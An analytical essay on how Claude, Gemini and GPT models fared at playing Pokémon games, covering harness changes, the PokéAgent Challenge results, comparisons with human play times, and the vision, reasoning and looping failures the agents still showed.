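Because Hershey's harness stayed simple, the Claude runs are the best long series available for comparing models. Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 got stuck at roughly the same point in the story as 3.7 Sonnet, though they reached it sooner. Opus 4.5 was the first to get past both Erika's gym and the Rocket Hideout.

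Hershey did make changes during those 15 months, in both directions:

- He removed the critic, the hints for understanding the pictures, and much of the general advice in the prompt.
- He lifted limits on note files and button presses that had been there to prevent mistakes.
- He extended the navigator to water once Claude got far enough to use SURF.
- He labeled the sliding arrow tiles as obstacles and delayed each screenshot until the character had stopped spinning, which made the Rocket Hideout easier.
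- For Opus 4.7, he added a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for saving screenshots to look at later.
- He also let Opus 4.7 queue more button presses in one step, and press A several times in a row in menus and conversations.

The zoom tool was presumably meant for Victory Road, where earlier models had trouble recognizing the floor switches, but Opus 4.7 could see them without it. The extra button presses allowed per step may have mattered more. Running from a wild Pokémon takes several presses, so Opus 4.7 could do it in fewer steps, which left more room in the context window for the puzzle. The extra presses also make Opus 4.7's step count look better than it should. One viewer suspects that it needed more presses than Opus 4.6 to get equally far.

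Nobody has tried an older Claude in the newest harness, so the best argument that the model made the difference is that Opus 4.6 was already close to finishing. It was stuck at the boulder puzzles of Victory Road, near the end of the game, and Opus 4.7 could recognize the switches there. People who followed the runs consider Opus 4.7 only somewhat smarter overall.

The apparent improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is much larger, but most of it comes from two buildings where one run of Opus 4.5 went badly. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, while Opus 4.5 needed around 200,000. Opus 4.5 spent more than 160,000 steps in Silph Co. and the Cinnabar Mansion. It used at most 70,000 on everything else, including its time in Victory Road, and 70,000 is a little over twice the number Opus 4.6 needed to reach Victory Road. I wouldn't expect a second run of Opus 4.5 to get stuck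 for exactly as long.

### Gemini with less help

Zhang's harness became more like Claude's. According to Karten and colleagues, Gemini also had a notepad by the middle of 2025, and it could place markers on the map, run code and create tools.

Zhang then removed the map, the prepared pathfinder and boulder strategist, and the list of walkable squares. A Gemini model finished Blue without them in early 2026, about two months before Claude's victory. It could still write Python scripts to plan its routes. Viewers describe this harness as comparable to Claude's, which seems about right. Gemini had to program its own navigator, while Claude had a ready-made one, but a good program could plan routes beyond the edge of the screen.

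Gemini still finished first with a harness similar to Claude's, which makes it harder to attribute its lead to the harness. In 2025 it was reasonable to credit the harness for most of the gap between them. The later result doesn't show how well the original Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done with so little help, because the model had also changed.

### Playing FireRed from screenshots

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had beaten FireRed, the remake of Red, "with a minimal, vision-only harness." Anthropic added, in the announcement as Hu quotes it, that earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with extra tools.

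The news site ThePrint reported that the model also had no access to guides, which is misleading. Fable 5 had no guide in its prompt, but Hu's FireRed run showed that it remembered much of one from training. In August 2026, Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* reported that the model remembered the region in Sapphire, another third-generation game, about as completely. In the Sapphire run, Fable 5 made 2,000 decisions in just over seven hours, at a cost of $93.87, and progressed faster than in the FireRed run.

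*GameBoyWorlds* shows how much this kind of memory can matter. An agent playing Red set a goal of meeting Professor Oak on the first frame. Within 100 rounds it had left the house, chosen a Pokémon, beaten its rival and reached the next city. The same agent then played Pokémon Brown, a fan-made game in which the player gets the first Pokémon by walking south to a neighboring town. It didn't try to leave the starting town in the first 100 rounds, then got stuck in a loop and never got a Pokémon.

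The two openings may differ in difficulty, but walking south out of town isn't hard. The agent seems to have remembered its plan for Red, but in Brown it would have had to explore. Newer models may therefore have improved less at exploring than the completed games suggest.

Some programmers suspect that the companies now train their models on Pokémon deliberately, since Google's chief executive publicized Gemini's first success. There is no direct evidence of this. People who followed Claude doubt that Anthropic does, because the company could have started much earlier and the improvement has been gradual. Ordinary training on internet text would include many walkthroughs anyway.

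### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues built their contest to separate the model from the harness. Besides the battles, it has a speedrunning track, in which agents play the opening of Pokémon Emerald until they beat the first gym leader. Every agent has the same 15 milestones and receives pictures of the game and the species, levels, condition and HP of its party, but no list of items or moves and no information about puzzles. The contest ranks agents by milestones reached, then time, then number of actions. Each time an agent outputs button presses, that counts as one action, regardless of the number of presses.

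The organizers describe each harness by what it shows the model, which tools and memory it provides, how it gives feedback, and whether anyone has trained the model further. They then keep the harness fixed and change the model, or do the reverse.

Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest of five models run with the organizers' own harness, averaging about 2 hours 24 minutes. The harness includes a pathfinder, a memory, and separate helpers for battles, puzzles and self-review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached every milestone, but its runs took from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes and cost three to four times as much as Gemini's. GPT-5.2 came in between.

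Changing the harness made a larger difference. Without one, the best models completed effectively none of the route. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. Coding programs such as Claude Code and Gemini CLI gave the models tools for pressing buttons and finding paths, but the agents lost track over thousands of decisions and often wrongly assumed they had passed a milestone. The same kinds of models succeeded with the organizers' harness. The organizers credit its better memory and more detailed plans, but it differs from the coding programs in several ways at once, so the comparison can't show which difference helped.

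Unlike the games on the streams, this one keeps running while the agent thinks. Every agent is timed by the same clock, but those on faster servers have an advantage. Gemini 3 Flash finished before Gemini 3 Pro even though it took more actions. In the public contest, the team Deepest used the fewest actions, 649, but came fifth with a time of 2 hours 4 minutes. The winning team, Heatz, took 1,608 actions and finished in 40 minutes.

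Heatz had a language model divide the route into smaller goals and write a script for each, then trained a fast neural network to imitate the scripts and improved the network through practice. The runner-up used a network trained by practice alone. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six completed the route, and the fastest team that relied on a language model throughout took 1 hour 29 minutes. On this task, using a language model to write scripts for training a player worked better than having it play the game directly.

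### How long a person takes

The 26-hour average for Pokémon Red covers only players who finished the game and reported a time. Some of them will have played before or used a guide.

In a made-up example, ten children start the game. Five finish in an average of 26 hours, and the other five give up after 15. The reported average is 26 hours, but the group has played for 205 hours and finished five games, or 41 hours per finished game. The group has no typical finishing time, because half of the children never finished. The reported average leaves out the children who gave up, while Claude's critics count its abandoned runs.

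Still, even 41 hours is far less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed for three badges. GPT-5.1 came much closer to human speed on Crystal. Its 108 hours were about three times what a person needs, but that estimate has the same weakness.

Comparing GPT-5 with a person by counting steps instead would be misleading, because one of its steps can contain many button presses. GPT-5 finished Red in 6,470 steps, while a person who pressed one button a second for 26 hours would make 93,600 presses, about fourteen times as many.

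The PokéAgent Challenge avoids much of this by timing people on the same short route, which few players would abandon. An average player took 1 hour 22 minutes and a top speedrunner took 18 minutes. The best language-model team was slightly slower than the average player and took five times as long as the speedrunner. *SpeedrunBench* compares its models with the record, which makes them look worse than a comparison with ordinary players would.

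### Which failures remained

The models improved most at reading the screen. In early 2025, they had trouble finding the three Poké Balls on the table where the player chooses a first Pokémon, and sometimes took the wrong one by accident. Opus 4.5 found the right one easily and recognized most doors and important buildings. Opus 4.7 could zoom in and tell which way the arrows in the Rocket Hideout pointed. It also understood that opponents start a fight when the player walks into their line of sight, and could avoid them, whereas Opus 4.5 had treated these fights as random.

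Karten and colleagues cite Zhang's finding that vision errors were still a leading cause of failure for Gemini 3 Pro on Crystal. Better vision also wasn't always enough. In Victory Road, Opus 4.7 saw a switch correctly but reasoned badly about it. It took nearly a day to realize that it should keep pushing a boulder left, although its notes and screenshots showed the switch there.

Models also continued to act on false beliefs. Gemini 3 Pro assumed that the left and right buttons controlled the radio in Crystal, when it needed up and down, and spent hours in a loop without testing this. It also often ignored what characters in the game had told it about a puzzle. Karten and colleagues report that the typical failure of Claude models was to follow false information in their context for a long time, that Gemini models tended to switch back and forth between conflicting goals, and that GPT models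 stuck with poor plans for hours or days. They give no counts, and Claude and Gemini have both done all three on the streams, so these patterns are better treated as observers' impressions than as fixed traits of each family.

Loops became shorter, at least in familiar games. Opus 4.7 was quicker than Opus 4.5 to notice that an approach wasn't working and try another. Observers disagree about whether it was quicker than Opus 4.6, and one calls it a bit more stubborn.

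Giving up sooner sometimes wasted time. When Opus 4.7 had trouble in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it left to get FLASH to light it. A human player needs the light, but Claude's harness marks the walkable squares even in the dark, so the trip was unnecessary. A viewer who looked at the raw step data found that Opus 4.7 often entered a dungeon, left to do something else, and came back later. Some of those dungeons were puzzles it could have solved by staying. How long a stuck agent should persist depends on whether the answer is nearby, which the agent doesn't know.

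There is much less evidence about panic. Nobody seems to have repeated Google's observation with a later Gemini model or counted how often Gemini 3 Pro neglected its tools when its party was weak. Gemini 3 Pro finished Crystal without a loss and took care to preserve its HP, so it may rarely have faced the kind of danger that made Gemini 2.5 Pro panic, and its run may reveal little about how it behaves in a crisis. The accounts of Opus 4.7 don't cover panic either.

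Karten and colleagues do report "panic behavior" in weaker models, by which they mean that after a small mistake in battle, the models made further mistakes and lost games they could still have won. In one battle, Qwen-3-14B kept recalculating damage and checking basic type matchups while its time ran out. Google's paragraph was instead about low health and a forgotten pathfinder.

The same paper says that a critic prevents this kind of panic, and that the streamed agents had no way of evaluating their own decisions. But both Claude and Gemini had critics in 2025, and Gemini panicked despite having one. The organizers publish no comparison of their agent with and without its self-review. Running the same model with only the self-review removed would be a fairly easy way to test its effect, especially on a route that takes a couple of hours.
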